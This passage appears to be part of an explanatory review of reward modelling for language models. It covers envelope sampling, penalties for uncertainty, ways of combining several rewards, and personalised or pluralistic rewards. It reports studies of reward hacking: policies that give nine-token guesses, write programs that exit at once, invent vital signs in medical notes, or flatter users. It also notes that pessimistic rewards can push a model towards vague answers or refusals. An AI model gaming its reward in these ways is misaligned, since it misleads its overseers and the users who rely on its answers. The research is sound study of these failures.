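Escalation based on uncertainty misses responses that the reward model confidently overrates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, look for such responses before the final training. They assume a developer has a cheap AI judge and can afford a few reliable labels, perhaps from doctors or lawyers. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the policy with the corrected judge.

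Labelling a random sample of the current model's responses can miss the worst errors, which may involve responses that the model rarely produces now but that training will make common. The researchers therefore propose envelope sampling, which considers every reward function reasonably close to the judge's. For each response, it finds the highest probability that training with any of these rewards would give that response. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to one and uses them to sample responses for labelling. The researchers prove that this choice minimises the worst-case ratio between how often a trained policy could produce a response and how often the developer would sample it for checking.

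In one experiment, a user states a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising it with this judge at a KL coefficient of 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting model's typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all of those answers were already correct. With 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

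The researchers also trained a model to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure readings. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's rubric. When the eight were typical notes, the share of the model's notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the eight were chosen by envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. A stronger AI model labelled the notes in place of doctors, so the experiment measured how well the method corrects one AI model's judgments to match another's.

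Envelope sampling doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can find errors that a whole ensemble shares, but it assumes there is one true reward. If two experts would disagree on a note's label because they value brevity and completeness differently, the developer still has to decide whose label to use.

### When the disagreement is about values

All of these methods work best when some answers are simply right. Now suppose the ten scores come from ten people, or from reward models that each predict one person's judgment correctly, and that the scores are on a comparable scale. The policy can give a bland answer that everybody finds acceptable, a blunt one that most people like, or a specialised one that only two people find useful:

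| Answer | Scores | Mean | Cautious reward, β = 1 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | All ten give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | Eight give 2, two give −1 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Specialised | Eight give 0, two give 5 | 1.0 | 0.22 | −1.0 |

The blunt answer has the same scores as the response with invented sources, so the cautious reward penalises it by the same amount. The bland answer therefore wins, even though it is 1.5 points worse than the blunt one for eight people and 1.5 points better for only two, who in effect have a veto.

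A veto can be right when the two low scores reflect a real danger, as with the jailbreaks that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied. Most people would want the model to avoid such an answer even if eight users enjoyed it. But if two people merely dislike the tone, the veto makes the model worse for everyone else.

Cautious scoring can also lower the reward for answers that only a minority values, such as information about the Pell Grant or the specialised answer here. The variance penalty is especially harsh because it counts a score far above the mean as heavily as one far below it. If the specialised answer improved so that its two supporters gave it 6 instead of 5, its reward would fall from −1.0 to −1.68, even though nobody would be worse off. Under the exact cautious formula, by contrast, raising anyone's score always raises the reward.

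These are calculations, and there is little evidence about how often such problems occur in trained models. None of the experiments above measured whether pessimism made answers blander or less useful to a minority. The closest evidence comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which used a much simpler setting, a grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave 4 points but counted as reward hacking. The method divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with disagreement, both within an ensemble and among three simulated annotators. This reduced the agent's trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard agent.

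The cautious agent also earned only 1.2 points per attempt on average. It still visited traps nearly three times per attempt, which should have earned it about 11 points, so it seems to have rarely reached the goal. The paper presents the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided the traps, but an agent that does this by achieving very little isn't much use. A language model trained in a similar way might learn to give vague answers or refuse, although this is an inference from a small artificial environment.

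Whether an ensemble's penalty reflects value disagreement depends on how its members were trained. If they were trained on the same pooled comparisons, they can all learn the same reward gap when annotators split 60/40 between two responses. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that scored pairs annotators disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. A penalty based on such an ensemble would mostly fail to detect value disagreement, so it would neither protect a minority nor give it a veto.

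The conflict becomes serious when scores differ because people disagree. That happens when a distributional reward model learns from individual ratings, when each reward model represents a different group, or when a developer penalises disagreement between annotators directly. A penalty can also put a minority at a disadvantage indirectly. If few training comparisons involve the answers the minority prefers, reward models may disagree about those answers simply because they had little relevant training data, and penalising either disagreement or unfamiliarity would then lower the answers' scores. This too is an inference, but it suggests developers should collect more comparisons from that group before they increase the penalty.

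A better penalty would apply only to errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes splitting a reward model's estimated uncertainty into two parts, one from people's inconsistency and one from stable differences between people. Developers could then penalise only the part from inconsistency. The paper doesn't test this in training.

Even a penalty that separated the two perfectly would still give the training algorithm only one number for each response. Escalation also produces one number, since the judge's verdict replaces the original score. Under the cautious rule, the blunt answer gets 0.43, the same score it would get if all ten people had rated it 0.43. The policy can't learn from that score that eight of the ten would have preferred the blunt answer to the bland one, or which eight.

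## How adding several rewards together can create loopholes

The scores in an ensemble all estimate the same quality, but developers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it cites its sources and how well it reads. Even when each score is accurate, their sum can reward bad answers.

Suppose one score measures style and another correctness, both out of 10. One answer scores 9 for style and 1 for correctness, and another scores 4 and 5. The sums are 10 and 9, so training on the sum favours the first answer, even though it is nearly all wrong. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at a KL coefficient β of 0.1 gives the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. Requiring at least 3 on each score reverses the choice, because only the second answer meets both minimums.

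A plain sum lets a point of style make up for a lost point of correctness. If the developer wants that trade, (9, 1) is the better answer, but if not, choosing it is reward hacking. The error is then in the exchange rate between the scores, so checking each score separately won't reveal it.

### When one reward drowns out another

The exchange rate between rewards depends on more than their weights. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the policy generate several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether a response becomes more or less likely.

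A reward that varies little within the group has little effect on the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) simulated two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the rewards are independent, the paper's formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

In another experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as its reward. The model began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them raised this to 68.8%. The readability formula was also at fault, since it gave English text nearly full marks for readable Japanese,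 including a score of 0.99 for one output.

Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't make them equally easy to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With each reward normalised separately, this change raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

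### Satisfying two rewards out of three

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, examined how a policy can get stuck on the easy rewards. On maths problems, they gave up to one point each for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length, so a short, well-formatted wrong answer earned 2 points out of 3. They measured accuracy and used the share of responses with this pattern as their measure of hacking.

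When Qwen3-4B was trained with equally weighted rewards, its average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while its accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Once most responses were short and wrong, the algorithm had few correct ones to reinforce.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It raises a reward's weight when its average lags behind the others, when it varies a lot relative to its average, or when it stops improving. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three maths tests:

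| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP gave the best accuracy but a lower overall average than equal weights, so it is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length. By default, the method doesn't prioritise any one quality. It helped accuracy because accuracy was the hardest reward to earn, and it would emphasise style just as much if style lagged. Developers can build in a lasting preference, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 60.2%, when the researchers favoured it two to one.

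Equal weights also gave a lower average than doubling the weight on accuracy, so training had not found the policy with the highest equal-weight total. This supports the idea that training got stuck. The training algorithm also mattered, since with the same equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% when the researchers normalised each reward separately and 54.3% when they used proximal policy optimisation. Adding the rewards together was not always harmful, since a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights, and to 18.6% with AMRP.

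In another task, models answered questions from retrieved passages and earned rewards for correctness and for citations. Weighting the two rewards equally raised Qwen3-4B's citation score from 48.4 to 63.7, but its correctness score only from 37.1 to 38.4. AMRP raised them to 74.6 and 43.7. Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.4 on correctness with equal weights and 65.7 with AMRP. In one case, the model cited the right document and described a government department but never gave the correct answer, "Rob Davies".

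The third task was open-ended conversation, with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tended to rise together, and AMRP improved their average by only about half a point out of 100. The main results come from single runs and depend on AMRP's settings. When the researchers varied the settings for the maths task, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%. It was always higher than with equal weights, but in two of eleven cases it was lower than the untrained model's.

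### Nine-token answers

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, illustrate the problem with a choice between guessing and reasoning. Suppose a response earns one point for being correct and one for being short. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it earns 1.1 points on average. Reasoning is correct 91% of the time, but only 10% of its responses are both short and correct, and the rest earn nothing for brevity, so it averages 1.01 points. The researchers prove that in this simplified setting, GRPO's average updates lead the policy to guess even if it starts out mostly reasoning.

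They then trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on maths, and the two smaller Qwen models on programming as well. Each run combined a reward for correctness with a second reward. Some of the second rewards were legitimate, such as those for maths answers under 200 tokens or programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Others were deliberately faulty. One rewarded negative final answers, which were right for only about 5% of the maths problems, and another rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, though no correct program ran that fast.

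To measure hacking, they compared each run with one trained on correctness alone and tracked how often the behaviour favoured by the second reward appeared. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts at a maths problem was correct:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | With the brevity reward | With the negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% |
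| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Each reward normalised, then added | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Floor on the second reward | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Second reward only if correct | 58.1% | 63.2% |

The untrained model scored 7.6%, probably because a 512-token limit cut off many of its answers. When the equal sum included the brevity reward, responses shrank to an average of nine tokens. For example, when the smaller Qwen model was asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, it answered only "1", but the correct answer is 4.

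On programming tasks, adding the 60-millisecond reward lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate from 59.3% to 35.0%. The 3-millisecond reward lowered it to 10.8%, and 91% of the resulting programs exited almost immediately. Larger models were also affected. With the negative-answer reward, the 30-billion-parameter model performed about as well as with correctness-only training for most of its run, then its accuracy collapsed to 4.4%.

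A small weight on the second reward only sometimes prevented this. Suppose GRPO compares eight wrong answers, only one of which is short. The short answer's advantage is about 2.65 whether brevity is worth 0.1 points or 1 point, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On hard problems, where whole groups of answers are wrong, a weight of 0.1 can therefore push the policy towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. With every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers, nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's answers ended up negative.

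The remedy in the last row is Trust-Anchored Gating. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. For Qwen3-4B, this made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. The two Llama models lost more accuracy, scoring 65.7% and 62.7% on single attempts with the gate, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone.

For two yes-or-no rewards, this is the same rule that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested, apart from a factor of two that GRPO divides out. Li and colleagues add a way to choose which reward comes first. They briefly train a separate policy on each reward and choose the reward that moves its policy least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. That reward was correctness every time. But a reward for something the model already does would also move it very little, so the test can't replace a judgment about which quality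 matters. The method also assumes that one quality has priority over all the others.

### Was the sum at fault, or one of the rewards?

To show that summing rewards causes hacking, an experiment has to keep the rewards fixed and change only how they are combined. The brevity runs do this. Training on correctness alone worked, and so did combining correctness and brevity with a gate, but adding them together failed. The brevity reward measured length accurately. The sum failed because it rewarded brevity even in wrong answers, where brevity has no value.

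The negative-answer runs combine two causes. One reward was faulty, and adding the rewards together let the policy collect it without solving the problem. The gate removed that opportunity, but deleting the faulty reward would have removed it too.

Yuan and colleagues changed only the weights, so their comparison also shows that how rewards are combined matters. But they didn't train on accuracy alone, so their results can't show how much the extra rewards reduced accuracy. It is even harder to tell what went wrong with the sycophantic ChatGPT update. OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial on its own, which suggests a problem with the combination, but this was an early assessment and not a controlled experiment.

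The same question applies to rubrics, because a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses controls that change only how the criteria are grouped for scoring, not the criteria themselves or the training algorithm. But better grouping can't supply a criterion that the rubric leaves out, and the rubrics in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues left some out.

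### Floors and constraints

A floor can apply to every response or only to the average. *CARE* (2026) uses the first kind, setting the whole reward to zero if a response breaks any one of a set of rules. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of responses, so that hard problems can have longer answers. An average floor is risky for qualities that every answer needs. For example, a policy that gives the (9, 1) answer half the time and the (4, 5) answer the other half averages (6.5, 3), which meets an average floor of 3 even though half its answers are almost entirely wrong.

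Algorithms usually enforce an average floor with a multiplier, an extra weight on the constrained reward. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows the multiplier rising while the policy breaks a limit on harm and falling once the policy meets it. In the example, an extra weight of 0.25 on correctness makes the two answers tie at 10.25. The algorithm therefore sets the weight instead of the developer, but each response is still scored by a weighted sum.

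Someone also has to choose the threshold. In the same paper, a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) requires the correct format 99% of the time, but warns that too high a threshold may be impossible to meet.

A floor doesn't help if it is set on the wrong reward. In the constrained runs by Li and colleagues, the floor required half the responses to earn the second reward and set no minimum for correctness. Once the policy passed that floor, the multiplier fell to zero and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still ended up guessing, probably because it no longer produced enough worked solutions to learn from. Taking the lower of the two rewards failed in the brevity test for a related reason. Correct long answers earned nothing, so the policy could learn only from short answers that happened to be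 right. These runs didn't test a floor on correctness, so neither result counts against one.

### Which methods keep the rewards apart

| Method | How it uses the separate rewards | What each response receives |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | Tracks each reward's average to update the weights | A weighted sum |
| Separate normalisation | Rescales each reward within the group | A sum of rescaled rewards |
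| Average floor | Compares each constrained average with its threshold | A weighted sum |
| Gate or veto | Checks the essential qualities of each response | One number, with no credit if an essential quality is missing |
| Set of policies | Trains for many different weightings | Usually a weighted sum for each weighting |

The first three methods mainly choose better weights. A gate keeps the rewards separate long enough to stop one from replacing another, although the algorithm still receives a single number. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly leaves some criteria out of the score during training. When Li and colleagues combined rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, random omission ended with 1.8% accuracy on Qwen3-4B, the same as a plain sum. The gate reached 45.2%, and rewarding correctness alone reached 50.3%.

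Developers can postpone the choice of weights until someone uses the model. They can train a small portfolio of policies, as in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), or a single policy that takes the weights as an input, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). Both approaches aim to cover the Pareto front, the set of results that can't improve on one quality without getting worse on another. But weighted sums can't select some compromises on that front. If the possible answers score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 5) on two qualities, policies trained on weighted sums would miss (4, 5), the only answer that scores at least 3 on both.

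These policies let people with unusual priorities choose their own trade-off, but they don't remove the loophole from any of the trade-offs. A user who weighted correctness and brevity equally could still get a nine-token guess.

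## Separate rewards for different people and groups

Developers can also keep separate rewards for different people. If some users want long answers and others want short ones, each group can have a reward that accurately reflects its preference. But developers then have to find out what each user wants and decide which answer to give them.

Researchers have tried four main designs:

| Design | What it needs | What training produces | What comes out | How it can fail |
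|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of raters | Each rater's labels and personal characteristics | A prediction for every rater | One verdict from a chosen jury | Whoever picks the jury can bias it |
| Worst-off group | Several comparisons per person, and the number of groups | One reward per group | One shared policy | The groups' rewards may not be comparable |
| Inferred user type | Several comparisons per person, including each new user | One reward that depends on the user | A different score for each type of user | The model may misjudge the user |
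| Calibrated set | The share of raters who preferred each response | Several weighted rewards | One policy per reward | The rewards may match no real group |

The first three date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They are now mainly useful for showing how the designs work.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) wanted developers to choose openly whose judgments a model follows. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The dataset also recorded the raters' gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed about 36% of the time.

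The model works much like a system that recommends films. It learns a numerical description of each comment, each rater and each group that raters belong to, and combines these to predict how a particular rater would judge a new comment. A developer then describes who should fill each of 12 jury seats. The program draws 100 juries that fit the descriptions, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages.

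On new comments, the jury model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error was 1.12 with the standard classifier and 0.65 with the jury model. For Asian raters, it was 0.83 and 0.62.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, these juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data, and non-binary people 31.5 times. The juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that raters found divisive.

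Gordon and colleagues built a classifier, but a developer could use the jury's score as a reward, which would still be a single number. If ten jurors rate a comment 0 and two rate it 4, the average is 0.67, so the jury's verdict is "not toxic". The two jurors are overruled, but anyone can see who sat on the jury and how they voted.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups people by their choices instead of their characteristics. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that best predicts their comparisons, retrains each model on its group's comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

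It then trains one policy for everyone. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The aim is to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward for group u. As *MPO* (2025) shows, this is equivalent to adding up the groups' rewards with whatever weights make the sum lowest. Because the algorithm averages over prompts before taking the minimum, a group can do worse on one prompt in return for doing better on others.

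In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users, and the algorithm sorted them all into the right groups by its fourth round. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

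The researchers then trained policies based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model, averaged over three tests, each with a different pair of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
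| Separate rewards, worst-off group first | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Separate rewards helped the second group without hurting the first. But nearly two-thirds of the second group's improvement over the top row also appeared when a single reward model learned from equal amounts of data from each group. A developer who knew the groups could get that part of the improvement by giving the minority's comparisons more weight. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

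A more basic problem is that the algorithm has to compare the groups' rewards to find the worst-off group, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix their levels. If one group's reward model happens to score everything far lower, training will optimize only for that group. Measuring each group's improvement over the starting model would remove this difference in level, but the groups' units could still differ.

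### Inferring what a user wants

A shared policy can't give long answers to one group and short answers to another unless it knows who is asking. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make the reward depend on the user. A network called an encoder reads a few of a person's comparisons and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

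P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together so that they predict the person's other choices. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to a standard one unless the comparisons justify moving it. A new user answers between two and eight questions, and the encoder estimates z from the answers, without information about the user's age, race or politics.

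The gaps between rewards can be much wider for some users than for others. To put everyone on the same scale, the researchers also tried replacing a response's reward with the average predicted chance that the user would prefer it to other responses. This average is always between 0 and 1, and using it as the reward improved policies in simulated robot tasks.

To test the method on language models, the researchers simulated users with UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI feedback. Some users always preferred the more helpful response, and the rest preferred the more honest one. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a standard reward model and 49.5% for the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

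The standard model couldn't have done much better than 50%, because the researchers removed every pair on which the two types agreed. The result shows that the encoder could tell the types apart, but its advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people often agree. Four types were also harder to distinguish than two. With the smaller GPT-2 model, accuracy was 74.8% for two types and 61.5% for four.

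Poddar and colleagues didn't train language-model policies with these rewards. In a robot task, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance, which would help users who don't want to answer many of them. Real users are harder to summarise, however, because the same person may want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a diagnosis.

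### Matching a 70/30 split without knowing who voted

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people's preferences depend too much on context to fit into stable groups. They look for a set of reward functions that disagree with one another in the same proportions as the raters do, without trying to identify any of the raters.

Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, whenever 70% of raters prefer A to B, the functions that score A above B hold 70% of the weight. Here is a set that matches three different splits:

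| Comparison | Function 1 (weight 0.5) | Function 2 (weight 0.3) | Function 3 (weight 0.2) | Weight behind the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | 70% |
| C or D | C | C | D | 80% |
| E or F | E | F | F | 50% |

The developer would then train a separate policy on each reward function. A low KL coefficient β can almost eliminate the minority's answer when there is only a single reward. With a calibrated set, each policy moves towards the answer its own reward function scores highest, so if A and B are the only possible answers, the policies that favour B still have 30% of the weight.

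A fairly small set of reward functions is enough to approximate the share of raters who prefer A to B. If we draw k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the share in the sample who prefer A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share among all raters. This variance is at most 1/(4k) for every pair, so the expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is also at most 1/(4k). At least one possible sample must do as well as this average. About 1/(4ε) functions are therefore enough to keep the mean squared error to ε, however large the population. For example, 25 functions can keep the typical error to 10 percentage points, and 100 can keep it to 5.

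The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it, because nobody can observe a rater's whole reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when all the vote shares are known, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, contrary to a famous conjecture in computer science.

They therefore use an approximate method that needs only soft labels, meaning the share of raters who prefer each option. The first reward model learns to predict these shares. The algorithm then subtracts that model's votes from the real shares and trains a second model on the difference. If 70% of raters prefer A but the first model votes entirely for A, the difference is −0.3, which pushes the second model towards B. After adding each model, the algorithm recalculates all the weights.

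Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight reward models for each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of only two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward function could, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. The comparison puts single functions at a disadvantage because it assigns the whole vote to whichever response the function scores higher, though a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict a 70/30 split by itself. They didn't train the separate policies, so nobody yet knows whether users would prefer them.

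A set of reward functions can match how people split on every pair of answers without matching their favourites. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50/50, but B is now the favourite of half the population. A set calibrated to the pairwise splits in the first population would also be calibrated to those in the second.

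Averaging the error over all pairs could also hide large errors on topics that matter mostly to a small group. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study stricter guarantees for reducing many people's rankings to a few. They prove that a small set of equally weighted rankings can always protect groups that agree on their top choices, though it can't always represent every pair proportionally. For example, if 20% of people put the same three answers at the top, in any order, a set of ten rankings can include at least two that do the same. Using this guarantee would require people to rank the same full list of answers, but most preference datasets contain only scattered comparisons.

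### Three ways to show disagreement

Once developers have several rewards or policies, they have to decide what users will see. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, distinguishes three goals. Its example is whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change.

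| Goal | What the user sees | What a test should check |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | One answer that explains all three views | Whether it covers the views people hold and adds no invented ones |
| Steerable pluralism | An answer from a chosen perspective, such as that of someone with limited mobility | Whether it matches what people with that perspective say |
| Distributional pluralism | One of the three views, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | Whether the model's proportions match the population's |

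Wu and Bodhwani identified 70 relevant works, of which 29 had both a clear goal and a real population to test against. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination of goal and population, giving 38 combinations in total. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, while 16 concerned steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism. None of the four included a check of whether an answer covered the views of a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence about how well Overton pluralism represents minorities.

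A model can also match a whole population well while misrepresenting groups within it. Suppose there are two equal groups, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reverses those figures still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly. A small overall error can hide a missing view. If people split 70/20/10 across three options and a model gives 70/30/0, it misplaces only 10% of the probability but leaves out the view of one person in ten.

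Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the distribution of answers to American survey questions to test whether it could learn to match public opinion. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's answers by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement might therefore come from a better general level of randomness rather than from knowing what people think about each question.

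Training on one topic usually helped with others. For example, training on politics made the model match public opinion on trust in institutions more closely. But the model trained on survey questions lost accuracy on most topics in a general-knowledge test.

Another version, which learned from *Family Feud*, a game show based on surveys of 100 people, did better on the general-knowledge test but broke off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. The show's answers are only a few words long, which may have caused these problems. Jo didn't train a model on only the most popular answer in the same format, which would have separated the effect of short answers from the effect of including less popular ones.

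### What personalisation costs

Small groups supply little data. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members. If they split evenly on a question, the estimate of that split has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters who supplied the jury model's test data were Hispanic conservative men. Gordon and colleagues also had to drop about 4% of the jury seats that moderators had requested, because too few people in the dataset fitted the descriptions.

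One remedy is to use data from similar raters, as the jury model does, but this can make an unusual person look more typical than they are. Another is to collect more judgments from people whose judgments the model predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses AI to label most comparisons and can afford human labels for only some. Their method estimates where a human label would correct the AI most, then gives extra weight to people the AI represents poorly. At one setting, someone with a representation score of 0.7 out of 1 gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone with a score of 0.9.

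With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, this method closed 75–86% of the gap between policies trained entirely on AI labels and policies trained entirely on correct labels. However, both the people in this experiment and their "human" labels were synthetic, and real people may be less consistent and harder to predict.

Collecting personal data also puts raters' privacy at risk. Jury learning requires data on raters' characteristics, which could include their sexual orientation, and an attacker might recover this information. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters and using differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about one person from the results. Poddar and colleagues don't ask for such characteristics, although a record of someone's choices may reveal them anyway. Pairwise calibration doesn't require a record of which votes came from the same person,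 but without that information a developer can't check whether the set represents a particular group well. A separate panel of volunteers who agree to share their characteristics could provide that check.

Rewards based on groups can also produce stereotypes. The average error of Gordon and colleagues' model fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when they gave it the raters' groups, and to 0.61 when they added the raters' individual identities, so group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups mostly agree, to check whether the models' answers show differences between groups that don't exist.

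A reward that fits each user closely may also encourage flattery. If someone usually prefers answers that agree with them, an accurate model of their preferences will reward agreement, whether or not the answers are true. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that user feedback can have this effect even without separate rewards. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward functions to one for every user, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation will create echo chambers.

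Developers could reduce this risk by letting the personal reward control length, tone and technical level while a shared reward controls accuracy. The personal reward would still cover many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found in human comparisons, where length and detail were the most common cause. None of the experiments with the four designs tested for flattery, so this remedy is only a reasonable guess.

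Separate rewards may also be easier to hack. Each may be learned from less data than a pooled reward, and a policy trained on only one of them has no other reward to offset that reward's errors. In a calibrated set, the later reward models learn from the errors left by earlier ones, and some of those errors are due to chance. Four raters drawn at random from an evenly divided population, for example, will all agree one time in eight. A policy trained on a reward that has learned these chance errors could exploit them, though the experiments didn't measure this either.

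Sampling answers in proportion to the population can satisfy fewer users than always giving the most popular answer. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 70% of them. Giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, on average, though the minority now gets its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling for creative work, where variety is useful. It works poorly for medical advice, because a patient who asked twice could get conflicting answers. When the answer affects only the user, asking which kind they want can satisfy both groups.

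### Who sets the safety limits

Suppose 2% of raters prefer a response that explains how to sabotage a power station. In a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions, those with 2% of the weight will score that response above the alternatives, and sampling from the resulting policies could produce it about once in every 50 such requests. A steerable model would give it to anyone who preferred it. The people harmed would mostly be outside the conversation, so the user's preference can't justify the answer. Someone has to decide which requests the model will refuse regardless of its rewards.

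Halpern and colleagues offer a way to remove extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration, but their method doesn't replace a safety rule. A function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best single function does. In MultiPref, an average of 37% of raters oppose the majority on each pair, so an outlier would have to disagree with raters more than 74% of the time. A function that matched most people's tastes but rewarded sabotage would easily pass. The test measures unpopularity, so it could also remove harmless but unusual preferences while keeping a widely shared prejudice.

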